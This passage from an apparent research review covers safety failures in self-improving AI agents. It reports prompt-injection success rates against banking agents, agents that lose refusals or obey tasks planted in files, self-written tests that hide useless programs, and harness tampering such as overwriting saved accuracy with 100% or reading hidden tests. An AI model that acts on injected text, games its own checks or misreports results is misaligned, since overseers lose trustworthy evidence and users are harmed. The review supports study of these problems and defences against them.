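ReasoningBank raised utility more than SkillOpt did, and attack success fell by 2.2 points. A more capable agent is therefore not always easier to attack. Attacks on the agent with ReasoningBank still succeeded in nearly half of the runs, so it was far from safe.

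Some of the regressions are due to chance rather than the edits. The unmodified agent's results on the same tasks differed between lineages in 10 of 135 comparisons. If half of such differences look like losses, chance alone would produce about five regressions per method.

### Exposure and success once exposed

An attack of this kind can work only if the agent reads the hidden text and then obeys it. The researchers measured the two steps separately. Exposure, E, means that the hidden text reached the model, and S means that the attack succeeded:

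P(S) = P(E) × P(S | E) + P(not E) × P(S | not E)

No attack succeeded in any of the 579 runs without exposure, so the second term is zero. Attack success is then exposure multiplied by the success rate once exposed:

- Unmodified agent: 0.820 × 0.605 = 0.496
- SkillOpt: 0.943 × 0.562 = 0.530
- ReasoningBank: 0.802 × 0.591 = 0.474

With SkillOpt, the agent encountered hidden instructions more often but obeyed them in a smaller share of encounters. By Shapley's method, which averages over both orders of changing these two factors, greater exposure raised the overall attack success rate by 7.2 points, and the lower success rate per encounter reduced it by 3.8.

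The learned document probably explains the greater exposure. Its advice to inspect past transactions and referenced files before acting helps with ordinary tasks but also leads the agent to read text that attackers can write. The share of attacked runs in which the agent read such text rose from 86.7% to 97.0%, and exposure rose for all nine attack goals. The researchers did not test this explanation directly with an ablation, which would mean deleting the advice and rerunning the agent.

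The success rate could have fallen without the agent becoming more resistant. Attacks succeeded in 201 of the unmodified agent's 332 exposed runs and in 212 of the SkillOpt agent's 377, so 45 more exposures came with only 11 more successes. If the additional exposures occurred mostly in tasks where the attack seldom works, the rate would fall even if the agent responded to each attack exactly as before.

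### A broken agent that looked safe

With AWM in its original format, attacks succeeded in only 19.5% of runs, by far the lowest rate in the study. Utility also fell sharply, to 0.319, for the same reason.

AWM was written for web-browsing agents that express each action as text between tags. The banking agent calls its tools through a structured interface, where an action written as text has no effect. After reading workflows in the tagged format, the agent imitated them, writing actions as text and using no tools in 380 of 540 runs. Exposure fell to 0.299 because the agent seldom read anything. When it did read an attacker's text, the attack succeeded 65.3% of the time, the highest rate for any agent in the study.

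The researchers then removed only the tags, 24 to 28 from each workflow, and confirmed with thirty automatic checks that the steps, tool names and numbers were unchanged. Utility rose to 0.756, exposure to 0.909 and attack success to 0.575. Although the researchers devised this ablation after seeing the failure, it is strong evidence that the format caused the collapse, because nothing else in the workflows changed.

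The corrected agent had 18 gains and 16 regressions, and the highest rate of unauthorized changes in the study, so its results are not evidence that the workflows help. A developer who looked only at the original agent's scores would have attributed both its failures and its safety to the workflows.

### Disagreement between lineages

The table shows how each lineage changed relative to the unmodified agent, in percentage points.

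| Method and measure | First lineage | Second lineage | Third lineage |
|---|---|---|---|
| SkillOpt, utility | +11.1 | +15.6 | +2.2 |
| SkillOpt, exposure | +4.4 | +19.3 | +13.3 |
| SkillOpt, unauthorized changes | +0.7 | +12.2 | +17.8 |
| SkillOpt, attack success | −7.4 | +7.3 | +10.4 |
| ReasoningBank, utility | +8.9 | +11.1 | +15.6 |
| ReasoningBank, attack success | −3.0 | −1.5 | −2.2 |

With SkillOpt, utility, exposure and unauthorized changes rose in all three lineages, but attack success fell in one. The researchers therefore rely on the first three measures and claim no statistical significance. Even agreement among all three lineages is weak evidence, because a measure equally likely to rise or fall would move in the same direction in all three a quarter of the time. The smallest rise in unauthorized changes, 0.7 points, is also a difference of only one run.

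The researchers describe SkillOpt's result as "capability-attack-surface coupling," meaning that capability and contact with attackers rose together. The coupling looks loose, because the lineage with the smallest utility gain had the largest increase in unauthorized changes, while the lineage with almost no increase in those changes gained 11.1 points of utility.

Another weakness is the small number of tasks. Repeated runs of one kind of task are not independent, so the effective sample is 15 kinds of task, and a few of them account for most of the gain. SkillOpt's agent completed 13 more tasks than the unmodified agent, and ten of those were of the three kinds with repaired checkers. On the other 12 kinds, utility rose by only 2.8 points with SkillOpt and 6.5 with ReasoningBank. The security finding holds up better on those 12 kinds, where SkillOpt's exposure rose by 7.0 points and its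 unauthorized changes by 7.5.

On the four kinds of task without training runs, the SkillOpt agent completed 29 of 36 tasks and the unmodified agent completed 33. The learned advice may therefore help mainly with familiar tasks. The researchers also gave SkillOpt's documents to a second model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, but that model already read the hidden text in every attacked run without them. Its exposure could not increase, so this test could neither confirm nor refute the main result.

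### Placebo edits

Extra text in a prompt can change an agent's behavior regardless of what it says. A placebo edit controls for this by replacing the learned text with generic text. With placebos, utility was 0.763 for SkillOpt and 0.696 for ReasoningBank, which is 7.4 and 16.3 points lower than with the learned text. Most of the gain in capability therefore seems to come from what the agents learned. Attack success was also higher with the learned text, by 3.7 and 5.9 points.

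The security comparison is much weaker. It covers only three of the nine attack goals, and SkillOpt's difference is about five runs. It also omits exposure, the measure behind the study's main explanation. The choice of goals also affects the result. On these three, attacks succeeded slightly more often against the ReasoningBank agent than against the unmodified one (0.474 vs. 0.452), but across all nine they succeeded less often.

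The placebos also differed in length from the text they replaced. SkillOpt's were about twice as long or more, and ReasoningBank's were about a third shorter, so the researchers treat the comparison as a rough check.

Adding a placebo of equal length can change a study's conclusion. In *Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?* (2026), agents with generated data-science skills passed 67.5% of tasks. Agents given equally long advice about office supplies passed 66.9%, and agents with no added text passed 68.3%, so the skills had no measurable benefit. *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) describes a placebo that also matches the style of the real text. Partway through a task, an agent's saved notes were replaced with equally long notes from a different task. Success fell by 11.5 points, nearly as much as when the notes were erased (14.1 points), so the agent evidently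 needed the specific information in its own notes.

### Misevolution beyond banking

The banking agents learned from ordinary tasks, and no attacker influenced their training. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) calls self-modification with unintended and possibly harmful results "misevolution" and looks for it in four parts of an agent.

After a coding agent saved strategies to memory over three rounds of software tasks, the share of harmful code requests it refused fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. The share for which it produced harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Memory can also make an agent's behavior worsen suddenly. A simulated customer-service agent's rate of unsafe behavior was stable for more than 50 rounds, then jumped after the agent granted one unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and came to associate refunds with high ratings.

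An automatic search improved an agent's workflow, which combined several model calls to solve programming problems. The best version wrote three answers and selected one. Refusals of harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, apparently in part because the selection step favored detailed answers, including harmful ones.

Every language model that trained on its own generated data became less safe. A computer-use agent that trained on its own failures stopped refusing harmful instructions and no longer avoided phishing sites.

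Agents created a tool for a harmless task and then faced a similar task with a security risk. On average, they handled the second task unsafely in 65.5% of cases. Shao and colleagues also offered agents outside software containing hidden malicious code, and even the most cautious model refused it only 7.3% of the time. These rates are alarming, but they don't show that self-modification made the agents less safe, because the study reports no comparable rates from before self-modification.

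Most of the before-and-after tests measure whether an agent refuses a harmful request from its own user. In the banking study, the user is honest and the danger comes from text the agent reads, so the two sets of results concern different failures.

*Appreciation Teaches Unauthorized Execution* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also studied hidden instructions, but found that agents became more willing to obey them. During training, a user repeatedly asked an agent to read a file and do the task described in it, then praised the result. In the test, the user asked only for a report or summary, and an outsider had added a task to the text. The agent had to read the text in every test, so the change cannot be explained by the agent reading it more often. After 12 training conversations, an agent using GPT-OSS-120B carried out the outsider's task in 53.5% of runs on average, up from 4.7%.

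To find out what the training had lacked, they also tested another model. After ordinary training, attacks succeeded 35.8% of the time. Adding conversations in which the agent only read harmless text barely changed the rate (35.0%). When the added text contained a task and the user praised the agent for leaving it alone, the rate fell to 5.8%. The agent had apparently learned to carry out any task it found in a file because no example had shown it when to refrain.

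The result for ReasoningBank also depends on the kind of danger. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested AWM and ReasoningBank on harmful requests in web browsing and household tasks, after the agents had learned only from harmless ones. In one browsing test with ReasoningBank, GPT-4o's rate of harmful behavior rose from 37% to 51%. With a placebo of equal length, the rate was 38%, so the content of the memories caused the increase. Zhao and colleagues explain that memories of completed tasks make an agent more likely to act when it should refuse. Adding memories of refusals reduced the harm but made the agent refuse more harmless requests.

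When Shao and colleagues told the coding agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules, the rate of harmful code fell from 20.6% to 13.1%, still far above the original 0.6%. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Practice Makes Unsafe*, obtained a larger reduction with a filter that checks each skill when the agent writes it and again when the agent retrieves it. Their agents had learned from malicious tasks as well as harmless ones. The filter cut harm in later harmless tasks from 21.3% to 4.0%, but the agents completed fewer of those tasks because some unsafe skills contained steps the agents needed.

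## DoppelVet, self-written metrics and harms the verifier cannot see

SkillOpt's validation test accepted banking agents that made more unauthorized changes, because it measured only how well they did ordinary tasks. *DoppelVet* (Duan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes the general problem: two edits can give a verifier exactly the same evidence although only one of them is safe. It calls such edits verifier-equivalent. The problem can get worse when an agent writes its own verifier, and several experiments from 2026 bear on how much outside grading such an agent still needs.

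### Two routes with the same score

The clearest example comes from AI Safety Gridworlds, a 2017 collection of small grid games. In one game, the agent must reach a destination without disturbing sushi on a conveyor belt. The verifier reads only the task reward and the number of steps. Duan and colleagues ran every edit in a finite set of programs and found four that earned a reward of 50 in five steps. Two got a hidden safety score of 50, and the other two got 0 because they displaced the sushi.

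Researchers call this the side-effects problem. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an agent that should carry a box across a room without breaking a vase. The designer can easily reward the delivery, but listing everything the agent should leave alone is very difficult.

Recalibrating the verifier does not help. Let r(u) stand for all the values that the verifier reads about edit u, and let g be the rule that turns those values into a decision. If r(u) = r(v), then

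g(r(u)) = g(r(v))

because a function gives equal outputs for equal inputs. A recalibration c changes the rule to g(c(r)), and the same argument applies. In the sushi game, a stricter threshold rejects all four edits and a looser one accepts all four. A rule that decides partly at random would accept each of them with the same probability.

The proposition doesn't imply that every group of equivalent edits contains a harmful one. Duan and colleagues found mixed groups in four of the six games they tested.

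### Building a matched alternative

DoppelVet gathers further evidence by finding an equivalent edit that behaves differently and comparing the two.

1. The system copies the agent's current state, runs the proposed edit on a fixed set of tasks, and records every value that the existing verifier uses.
2. It generates alternative edits and runs them on the same tasks from the same state. For programs, it works through a finite set. For memories written in ordinary language, it changes one condition, such as what the agent must do before it uses a tool.
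3. It discards every alternative whose readings differ from those of the proposed edit. From the rest, it picks the one whose visible behavior differs most.
4. A language model reads the records of both runs and rates how much risk the proposed edit adds. It does this twice, with the records in opposite orders, because such judges can favor whichever record comes first or second. The system averages the two ratings.
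5. The system accepts the edit if the average is below a lower threshold and rejects it if the average reaches an upper one. It abstains if the average lies between them or if the two orders lead to different verdicts. An accepted edit must also pass fixed checks, for example of its format.

In the gridworlds, the difference between two runs is measured as the share of board squares that differ plus the share of steps with different rewards. The reasoning is that if two runs look very different but score the same, the difference may include something the score leaves out. Neither share uses the hidden safety score. The method ranked a harmful alternative first in every gridworld case that had one. This was not always difficult, since a random choice in the game Sokoban would have found a harmful alternative 85.6% of the time.

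The search for alternatives takes far more computation than the comparison. With 20 alternatives and ten tasks, the system needs 200 runs of the agent, but only two calls to the judging model.

### How well the comparison detects harm

Duan and colleagues report detection as AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful edit gets a higher risk rating than a randomly chosen safe one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. They used 446 program edits, 186 of them harmful, and 265 customer-service conversations in which the agent used a stored memory, 40 of them harmful. Nine language models served as judges, and the table shows their average and the individual results for four.

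| Judging model | Programs, one run | Programs, DoppelVet | Tool use, one run | Tool use, DoppelVet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.651 | 0.970 | 0.694 | 0.786 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.493 | 0.925 | 0.674 | 0.855 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.983 | 0.984 | 0.752 | 0.940 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.994 | 0.996 | 0.895 | 0.937 |
| Average of nine | 0.762 | 0.940 | 0.681 | 0.826 |

In the "one run" columns, the model already reads the full record of what the agent did, so the proposition about identical evidence does not apply there. The improvement therefore measures the value of a second record for comparison. That record barely helped the two strongest models on programs, where they could recognize nearly all the harm from a single run, but even Claude Opus 5 gained 0.042 on tool use.

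The researchers also compared DoppelVet with other methods, mostly using Qwen2.5-32B as the judge. Measuring how much the two runs differ, without asking a model about risk, gave an AUC of 0.720 on programs. AgentDoG 1.5, a small model trained to flag unsafe agent behavior, scored 0.454, slightly worse than guessing. At thresholds chosen in advance, DoppelVet accepted 226 of the 260 safe edits and 10 of the 186 harmful ones, while AgentDoG accepted 205 safe edits and 169 harmful ones. However, gridworld programs are an unusual test for AgentDoG. On ATBench, a public set of tool-use records with safety labels, it scored 0.751, close to the 0.771 for an adapted DoppelVet.

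The main competitor was Verifier-as-Gatekeeper (VaG), which *When Self-Evolution Backfires* (Shang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduced to screen new skills. A skill must have the right format, must not lower the agent's success on held-out tasks, and must pass a language model's review for invented facts, contradictions and unsafe advice. VaG then adds skills one at a time, keeping only those that raise the performance of the whole set. In the DoppelVet tests, VaG reached an AUC of 0.796 on programs, using about twice as much input text as DoppelVet. But the version tested consisted of four critics that each read the record of one run. It left out the replay with and without the skill, so the result does not test VaG as designed.

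The judge's performance also depends on how the question is posed. GPT-4.1 had an AUC of 0.925 when it compared the two runs directly, but only 0.391 when it saw both runs and rated the proposed edit in absolute terms. Qwen2.5-32B did slightly better with the absolute rating (0.983) than with the comparison (0.970), so direct comparison is not always the best use of a second run.

The tool-use result is less secure than the result for programs. In those 265 conversations, the second run came from an agent without the memory, and the researchers had already checked that this run was safe. In 68 of them, the second run did not earn the full task reward that the first run had earned. A deployed system would have to produce its own alternative, which might be just as harmful as the proposed edit.

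Duan and colleagues tested automatic construction separately. Of 364 pairs of memories, 168 had identical task rewards, and 28 of those differed in safety. The comparison picked the safer memory in 17 of the 28 pairs, a result that random guessing would match or beat about one time in six. Agents using the selected memories attempted policy violations in 34 of 176 new conversations with DoppelVet's choices, 36 with VaG's and 40 with the original verifier's. These differences favor DoppelVet but are small.

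### Ten generations of edits

A single harmful edit can lead to more, because later edits build on it. Duan and colleagues therefore ran 464 starting programs through ten rounds of editing, starting each round from the latest accepted version. They switched off monitoring and rollback to isolate the acceptance decision. They count a lineage (a starting program and its successive accepted versions) as degraded if any accepted version has a lower hidden safety score than the starting program.

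| Acceptance method | Degraded at some point | Degraded at the end | Accepted a harmful edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original verifier | 30.39% | 7.76% | 47.41% |
| AgentDoG 1.5 | 18.32% | 7.97% | 25.22% |
| Model reads one run | 10.78% | 4.74% | 19.40% |
| VaG | 6.68% | 3.88% | 12.72% |
| DoppelVet | 0.43% | 0.00% | 0.86% |

With the original verifier, 141 lineages degraded, compared with two with DoppelVet. DoppelVet kept 89.58% of the safe edits it had a chance to accept, so it did not prevent degradation by rejecting nearly everything. Most of the lineages that degraded under the original verifier recovered by the tenth round without any safeguard.

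These games suit the method unusually well because they are deterministic, so a replay gives the same result, and the set of possible programs is small enough to search completely. The ten-round test does not include agents such as those in customer service, whose results vary from run to run and who might have written more different memories than anyone could list.

Shang and colleagues provide evidence from a more realistic setting that harm is hard to remove later. Their agent wrote skills over five rounds of Terminal-Bench 2 tasks. Without screening, its success rate peaked in the third round and then fell almost to its first-round level. Deleting the skills they identified as harmful recovered only 17% of the loss, which they attribute to later skills that inherited the same faulty reasoning. With VaG, performance rose in every round and finished 10 points above the unscreened agent's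 best. But VaG replays only 14 held-out tasks, so it can easily miss a skill that does slight damage.

### When no useful alternative exists

If DoppelVet finds no equivalent edit that behaves differently, it abstains and leaves the agent unchanged. This is cautious, but it prevents the system from adopting a good edit whose readings are unique. In two of the gridworlds, Vase and Island, alternatives with the same readings never differed in safety, so the method had no harm to find.

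The requirement for identical readings can also hide harm from DoppelVet. Suppose every five-step route to the destination crosses the conveyor belt, and a six-step route goes around it. DoppelVet would discard the safer route because it takes one more step. It would then compare the proposed route only with others that disturb the sushi, and the proposed route could look no worse than those.

A relative judgment also cannot show that an edit is safe. An edit that displaces one plate of sushi is better than one that displaces three, but it still does harm. Duan and colleagues acknowledge this, and their system never adopts the alternative automatically. Krakovna and colleagues instead used a baseline policy, such as doing nothing, as the point of comparison. This lets a designer separate the harm an agent causes from harm that would have occurred anyway. They note that the right baseline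 is often not obvious.

The system also needs to restore the agent's state and rerun the agent, which is easy in a simulated shop but often impossible with real customers. If an edit causes harm that the record doesn't show, such as a privacy breach on another company's server, the judging model cannot detect it in either order.

### Agents that write their own tests

DoppelVet adds evidence to a verifier that the developer sets and the agent cannot change. *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (Guo, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that can change its verifier too. A language model writes a program that plays an Atari game, along with tests for that program, and revises both over ten rounds. The researchers measure real performance by running the final program in 30 hidden episodes, where the game behaves slightly differently, for example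 by sometimes repeating the previous action.

They tried seven models on five games. All 35 final programs scored at least 0.70 out of 1 on the agent's own tests, but 15 did worse in the hidden episodes than a player choosing moves at random. For example, GPT-5.5's program for the submarine game Seaquest got a perfect score on the agent's own tests but earned no points in the game.

Six of those 15 programs played Pong, where random play scores −20.7 and the worst possible result is −21, so they were worse than random by at most 0.3 points. Even honest tests could also have missed some failures, because the changes to the games were hidden. Still, a self-score is of little use to a developer if it is high for both good and useless programs.

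Guo and colleagues state a general limit on acceptance rules that use only evidence the agent can see. Let α be the chance of rejecting an edit that does no harm and β the chance of accepting one that makes the agent worse. Then

α + β ≥ 1 − TV

Here TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between harmless and harmful edits in the probability of any event in the visible evidence. The bound holds because acceptance is such an event, with probability 1 − α for harmless edits and β for harmful ones, so the difference between these probabilities cannot exceed TV. If TV is 0.2, at least one error rate must be 40% or more. If TV is zero, the rule does no better than random guessing, which extends the DoppelVet proposition from two identical readings to two identical distributions.

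Their remedy, called SEAL, leaves the agent's tests in place but gives the final decision to a hidden audit. A fixed program runs the old and new versions in episodes the agent never sees. With audit scores b for the old version and c for the new one, it accepts the edit if

c ≥ b − max(δ, ρ|b|)

where δ and ρ set how large a loss to tolerate. The agent learns only whether the audit accepted its edit. After a rejection, the system restores both the old program and the old tests.

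Guo and colleagues compared SEAL with other rules on Breakout, a game in which the player uses a paddle to keep a ball in play. Random play scores 1.7 and a human scores 30.5. The table shows the results averaged across models, with three runs per model.

| Acceptance rule | Average final score |
|---|---|
| Accept every working edit | 9.1 |
| Agent may only make its tests stricter | 7.3 |
| Program must beat a trivial player | 6.1 |
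| Agent's own tests decide | 9.6 (five of the six models) |
| SEAL | 21.5 |
| SEAL, but the agent sees the audit scores | 15.4 |

SEAL beat unprotected editing with all six models. The harm from revealing the scores is less certain, because well over half of the measured difference comes from one model, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro, whose results with SEAL varied greatly between runs.

The conditions in this table did not all have the same number of proposed edits. When Guo and colleagues equalized that number in a pilot with four models, the average was 7.7 without protection, 13.9 when the agent's own tests decided, and 15.4 with SEAL. About four-fifths of the improvement required no outside evidence. It came from sometimes rejecting an edit, which prevented the agent from overwriting a strategy that worked. The pilot weakens the conclusion that an outside audit is necessary, although SEAL still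 had the highest average.

SEAL reveals to the agent at most one accept-or-reject decision per round, but it needs more from the developer, including hidden episodes and a trustworthy way to score them. In Atari, the game provides the score, much as Lean checks the proofs of the agents described earlier. The audit also covers only a sample of episodes, and in one run SEAL accepted an edit that raised the audit score from 12.7 to 14.2 but lowered real performance from 17.6 to 13.8.

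### A metric grown from ten examples

Many jobs, such as writing a report, have no built-in score. In *Who Grades the Grader?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) start from ten reference examples and let a program evolve the metric. The program uses small detectors, each of which looks for one kind of flaw, and searches for a combination that agrees with the references. Consensus on ungraded outputs further constrains the search. The researchers then audit the metric against a separate reference set that the search never uses.

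The separate set matters because ten examples are easy to match by luck. A detector that is right 70% of the time has about a 3% chance of agreeing with all ten. If a search tries 100 such detectors with independent errors, the chance that at least one agrees with all ten is about 94%.

The full method, Double Ratchet, evolves the metric together with the agent's skills. Zhang and colleagues tested it on programming, database queries and report writing. It produced between 88% and 110% of the improvement that the same skill-writing process achieved with correct answers or the best available scoring guide.

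An ablation supports the use of references. Removing the safeguards tied to them caused the metric to collapse into what the researchers call a "vacuous detector," while removing the process that manages the detectors over time did not.

References alone were not enough for reports, however. An independent judge found that the skills had evolved to game the scoring guide, and the researchers fixed this by adding one detector. Another judge, which took the task into account, then preferred the new reports to the originals in 77% of the pairs where it had a preference. So the method needed ten examples, a separate set for auditing, and a judge outside the loop. Because report writing has no correct answers, the evidence of success also depends on the judge that compared the reports being right.

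Fixed references cannot reveal every failure of a metric. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) points out that a set of old outputs can show that a judge still grades those outputs as before, but not that it grades a new agent's outputs correctly. If the new agent makes a kind of mistake that no reference contains, the judge can grade every reference as before and still miss that mistake.

Agreement with human grades can also improve for the wrong reason. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a loop that revised a judging model's instructions to bring its grades closer to people's. One revision accidentally replaced the whole scoring guide with a placeholder, and the judge stopped giving usable grades. The surrounding program silently filled in a 3 for every missing grade. A constant 3 was slightly closer to people's grades than the original judge's 4s and 5s, so the average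 error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the loop chose the broken judge. A human audit caught the mistake. The existing scoring code had handled an error badly, which is a separate danger from changes to that code.

### Improvement without outside scores

Some agents improve without any outside grades. In *Verify by Doing* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026), one harness carries out a task while another checks the result, and both can change between attempts. The checker uses tools to inspect the agent's output. With a budget spreadsheet, for example, it first looked only at labels and headings, but an updated version read the expense and revenue cells.

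Such inspection lets the checker see evidence outside the agent's own account. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) argues that a judge that reads only the conversation cannot tell whether a task succeeded when the proof is in another system. For example, if an agent reports that it updated a customer's record, a person or program has to open the record to confirm the change.

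The table shows the percentage of tasks solved on two benchmarks, one of office workflows and one of banking conversations, averaged over three runs.

| Method | AutomationBench | τ³ Banking |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no changes | 22.3 | 35.1 |
| Best of six attempts, original checker | 31.2 | 40.5 |
| Verify by Doing | 37.0 | 49.5 |
| Verify by Doing, checker cannot change | 35.4 | 47.1 |
| Search guided by benchmark scores | 42.6 | 56.4 |

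Without outside scores, the method achieved about 70% of the gain that the Huxley-Gödel Machine achieved with benchmark scores. The two methods also differ in other ways, so the gap does not measure the value of outside grading alone. Letting the checker change added only 1.6 and 2.4 points, each little more than its standard error.

Lin and colleagues also kept several parts fixed, including the task requirements, the acceptance rules, and the instructions for the model that reviews changes to the checker. A new checker replaces the old one only if this reviewer prefers its findings on the same outputs, regardless of which checker's findings are shown first. Both harnesses return to their original versions after each task, so a faulty check cannot affect the next task, but the agent also loses what it learned.

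## Auditing the edits themselves for tampering

DoppelVet and SEAL run an edited agent and judge what it does. An auditor can also read the edit and look for changes that would corrupt the results. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) tested how well language models can do this. The paper then used one model to audit the released records of five systems. The model flagged problems in 18.3% to 84.6% of iterations, but it is much less certain how many of those problems are real.

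### Where tampering occurs and what it breaks

Harness tampering is an edit that makes results look better, or breaks an integrity rule, without making the agent more capable. Wang and colleagues illustrate it with a large and mostly harmless change in which two lines replace the agent's accuracy with 100% just before the harness saves it. If the bug-fixing agent had fixed 58 of 100 bugs, the harness would save its accuracy as 100% instead of 58%.

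Agents can also cheat within a single task. *RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) presents a benchmark that detects when an agent doing machine-learning work raises its score by altering the evaluator or reaching held-out data. Later versions of a self-modifying agent can inherit an altered evaluator, so one dishonest edit may affect every later result.

Wang and colleagues give each case two labels. The first is the operation in which the fault occurs:

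- **Execution** loads, configures and runs a version of the agent.
- **Evaluation** turns the agent's outputs into scores or judgments.
- **Selection** decides which versions to keep.
- **Recording** stores versions, results and decisions.
- **Propagation** passes versions, records and memories to later iterations.

The second label is the obligation that the edit violates. The violations in this table are hypothetical edits to the bug-fixing agent's harness.

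| Obligation | What must hold | A violation |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement validity | A score supports the conclusion drawn from it | A bug counts as fixed if the program merely starts |
| Representational fidelity | A record matches what happened | The saved accuracy is 100% whatever the result |
| Procedural integrity | The harness follows the prescribed procedure | The new version gets three attempts where the rules allow one |
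| Authorization and access | The agent stays within its permissions | The agent reads the hidden tests |
| Protected artifacts and state | Protected files keep their contents | The edit deletes a difficult test |
| Provenance | Each result belongs to the right version and run | The new version's record contains an older version's score |
| Completeness | Every required item is present | The total leaves out the ten hardest bugs |

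The overwritten accuracy is therefore a failure of representational fidelity in recording. Other cases are harder to label. For example, leaving out ten bugs also makes the total misleading.

An auditor must be able to assign both labels by comparing the harness before and after the change. Neither label depends on what the model intended or whether the edit helped the new version. The auditor therefore does not have to guess at motives, but an edit can receive a label even if it did not raise the score.

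### Planted edits with known labels

Real changes to a harness have no verified labels, so nobody can score an auditor on them directly. Wang and colleagues borrowed fault seeding from software testing, where testers plant known faults in a program and count how many a check finds.

1. They took recorded changes from the Darwin Gödel Machine, the hyperagents and AFlow, a system that searches for better sequences of model calls. For each change they recovered every edited line and the original version of every file involved.
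2. They gave GPT-5.6 Sol real examples of tampering that people had found in such runs, and had it write one to five pairs of edits for each change.
3. One edit in each pair violates a specified obligation. The other goes in the same place and has the same apparent purpose, but violates nothing.
4. They inserted the planted edits among the real ones and gave the auditor the whole change along with the original files.

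For example, where a harness saves its accuracy, a harmful edit might save 100%, while its harmless partner might round the true figure to one decimal place. An auditor that distrusts every edit near a score would get one right and the other wrong. Recognizing GPT-5.6 Sol's coding style wouldn't help either, because both edits share it. fastText, a simple classifier that relies on the words in the code, classified only 56.2% of the edits correctly after training on 1,500 examples, so vocabulary is evidently a weak clue to whether an edit is harmful.

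The labels are correct only if GPT-5.6 Sol followed its instructions. If an edit labeled harmless accidentally broke a rule, an auditor that correctly flagged it would be marked wrong. Wang and colleagues had people check some of the planted edits, but the results are in a supplement that the posted paper does not include.

### What the auditors caught

The auditors had two tasks. In classification (1,765 test samples), the auditor received line numbers and decided whether those lines were tampering. In localization (1,801 samples), it had to find the tampering itself. The table shows results for nine auditors. "Located" is the share of planted tampering that the auditor found, and "false alarms" is the share of planted harmless edits that it flagged.

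| Auditor | Classified correctly | Located | False alarms | Cost of localization test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | 84.2% | 9.4% | $168.90 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 89.6% | 74.9% | 6.3% | $7.90 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 89.1% | 79.0% | 6.2% | $93.00 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.6% | 86.7% | 9.3% | $244.00 |
| Grok 4.6 | 83.6% | 59.8% | 3.2% | $120.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 80.0% | 58.7% | 7.4% | $68.60 |
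| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 56.0% | 24.8% | 0.2% | $14.70 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 53.7% | 48.2% | 35.2% | $3.60 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, trained for the task | 53.5% | 83.4% | 81.2% | $3.50 |

Claude Opus 5 was the best classifier, but GPT-5.6 Luna came within a point of it and cost far less. Wang and colleagues chose Luna to audit the real runs because its localization test cost less than half a cent per sample.

The trained Qwen model located almost as much tampering as Claude Opus 5, but it also flagged four-fifths of the harmless edits. Wang and colleagues describe the training as a substantial improvement, partly because the model's F1 score rose from 43.8% to 69.6%. F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of tampering caught. Since about half of the planted edits are harmful, an auditor that flagged every edit would have an F1 of about 67%, so the training seems mainly to have taught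 the model to flag more edits.

Even good auditors often mislabeled the tampering they found. Luna named the right operation for 40.2% of the planted edits and the right obligation for 46.0%, counting missed edits as wrong. Among the edits it located, it named the right operation about 54% of the time and the right obligation about 61% of the time.

The false-alarm rate covers only the planted harmless edits. Alarms about the real edits around them were not scored, yet the audit of real runs contains only real edits.

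### Findings in released runs

Wang and colleagues had Luna audit each iteration of the main runs, but not the baselines or ablations. In ADAS, a fixed improver writes new agents. ScientistOne, an automated research system, does not evolve its own harness, although its agents do edit their workspaces and shared settings. The iteration counts can be derived from the other figures.

| System | Iterations with a finding | Findings per iteration | Total findings | Iterations (approx.) |
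|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | 1.12 | 145 | 130 |
| Hyperagents | 73.6% | 0.94 | 425 | 450 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 63.1% | 1.18 | 166 | 141 |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 0.31 | 17 | 54 |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.18 | 21 | 115 |

The operations in which tampering was found also differed between systems. Luna placed 59% of the hyperagent findings in evaluation, 42% of the ADAS findings in execution, and 30% of the Darwin Gödel Machine findings in recording. Wang and colleagues infer that an audit of only one operation would miss much of the tampering. Auditing more than one is sensible, but Luna names the right operation for about half of the tampering it locates, so mislabeling could explain some of these differences.

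### How many findings could be false alarms

A low false-alarm rate per edit can produce a high rate per iteration. Suppose an iteration contains ten harmless edits, and each has an independent 6.3% chance of triggering an alarm. The chance of at least one alarm is

1 − (1 − 0.063)¹⁰ ≈ 0.48

Luna would therefore report tampering in about 48% of such iterations, even though none had been tampered with. On the same assumptions, false alarms alone would account for AFlow's 18.3% if each iteration had about three harmless edits. The Darwin Gödel Machine's figure would require 15 harmless edits per iteration, the hyperagents' about 20, and ADAS's about 29. The paper does not report how many separate edits a typical iteration contained.

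The ADAS figure is compatible with opposite conclusions. Luna would flag about 85% of iterations if each contained 29 harmless edits and no tampering. Because Luna locates 74.9% of tampering, it would also flag about 85% if each iteration contained one tampering edit and seven or eight harmless ones.

The 130 ADAS iterations produced 145 findings. That is closer to the 160 or so expected if each iteration contained one tampering edit than to the 235 or so expected if all the alarms were independent mistakes. Most ADAS changes seem to have contained something that triggered about one alarm.

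What Luna flagged in ADAS could still be harmless. A model that wrongly flags one kind of edit will probably do so again in the next iteration, so its false alarms are not independent. If every new ADAS agent contained the same unusual but legitimate feature, Luna could have flagged it more than a hundred times. Wang and colleagues also did not measure Luna's error rates on ADAS, because they planted edits only in changes from the other three self-improving systems.

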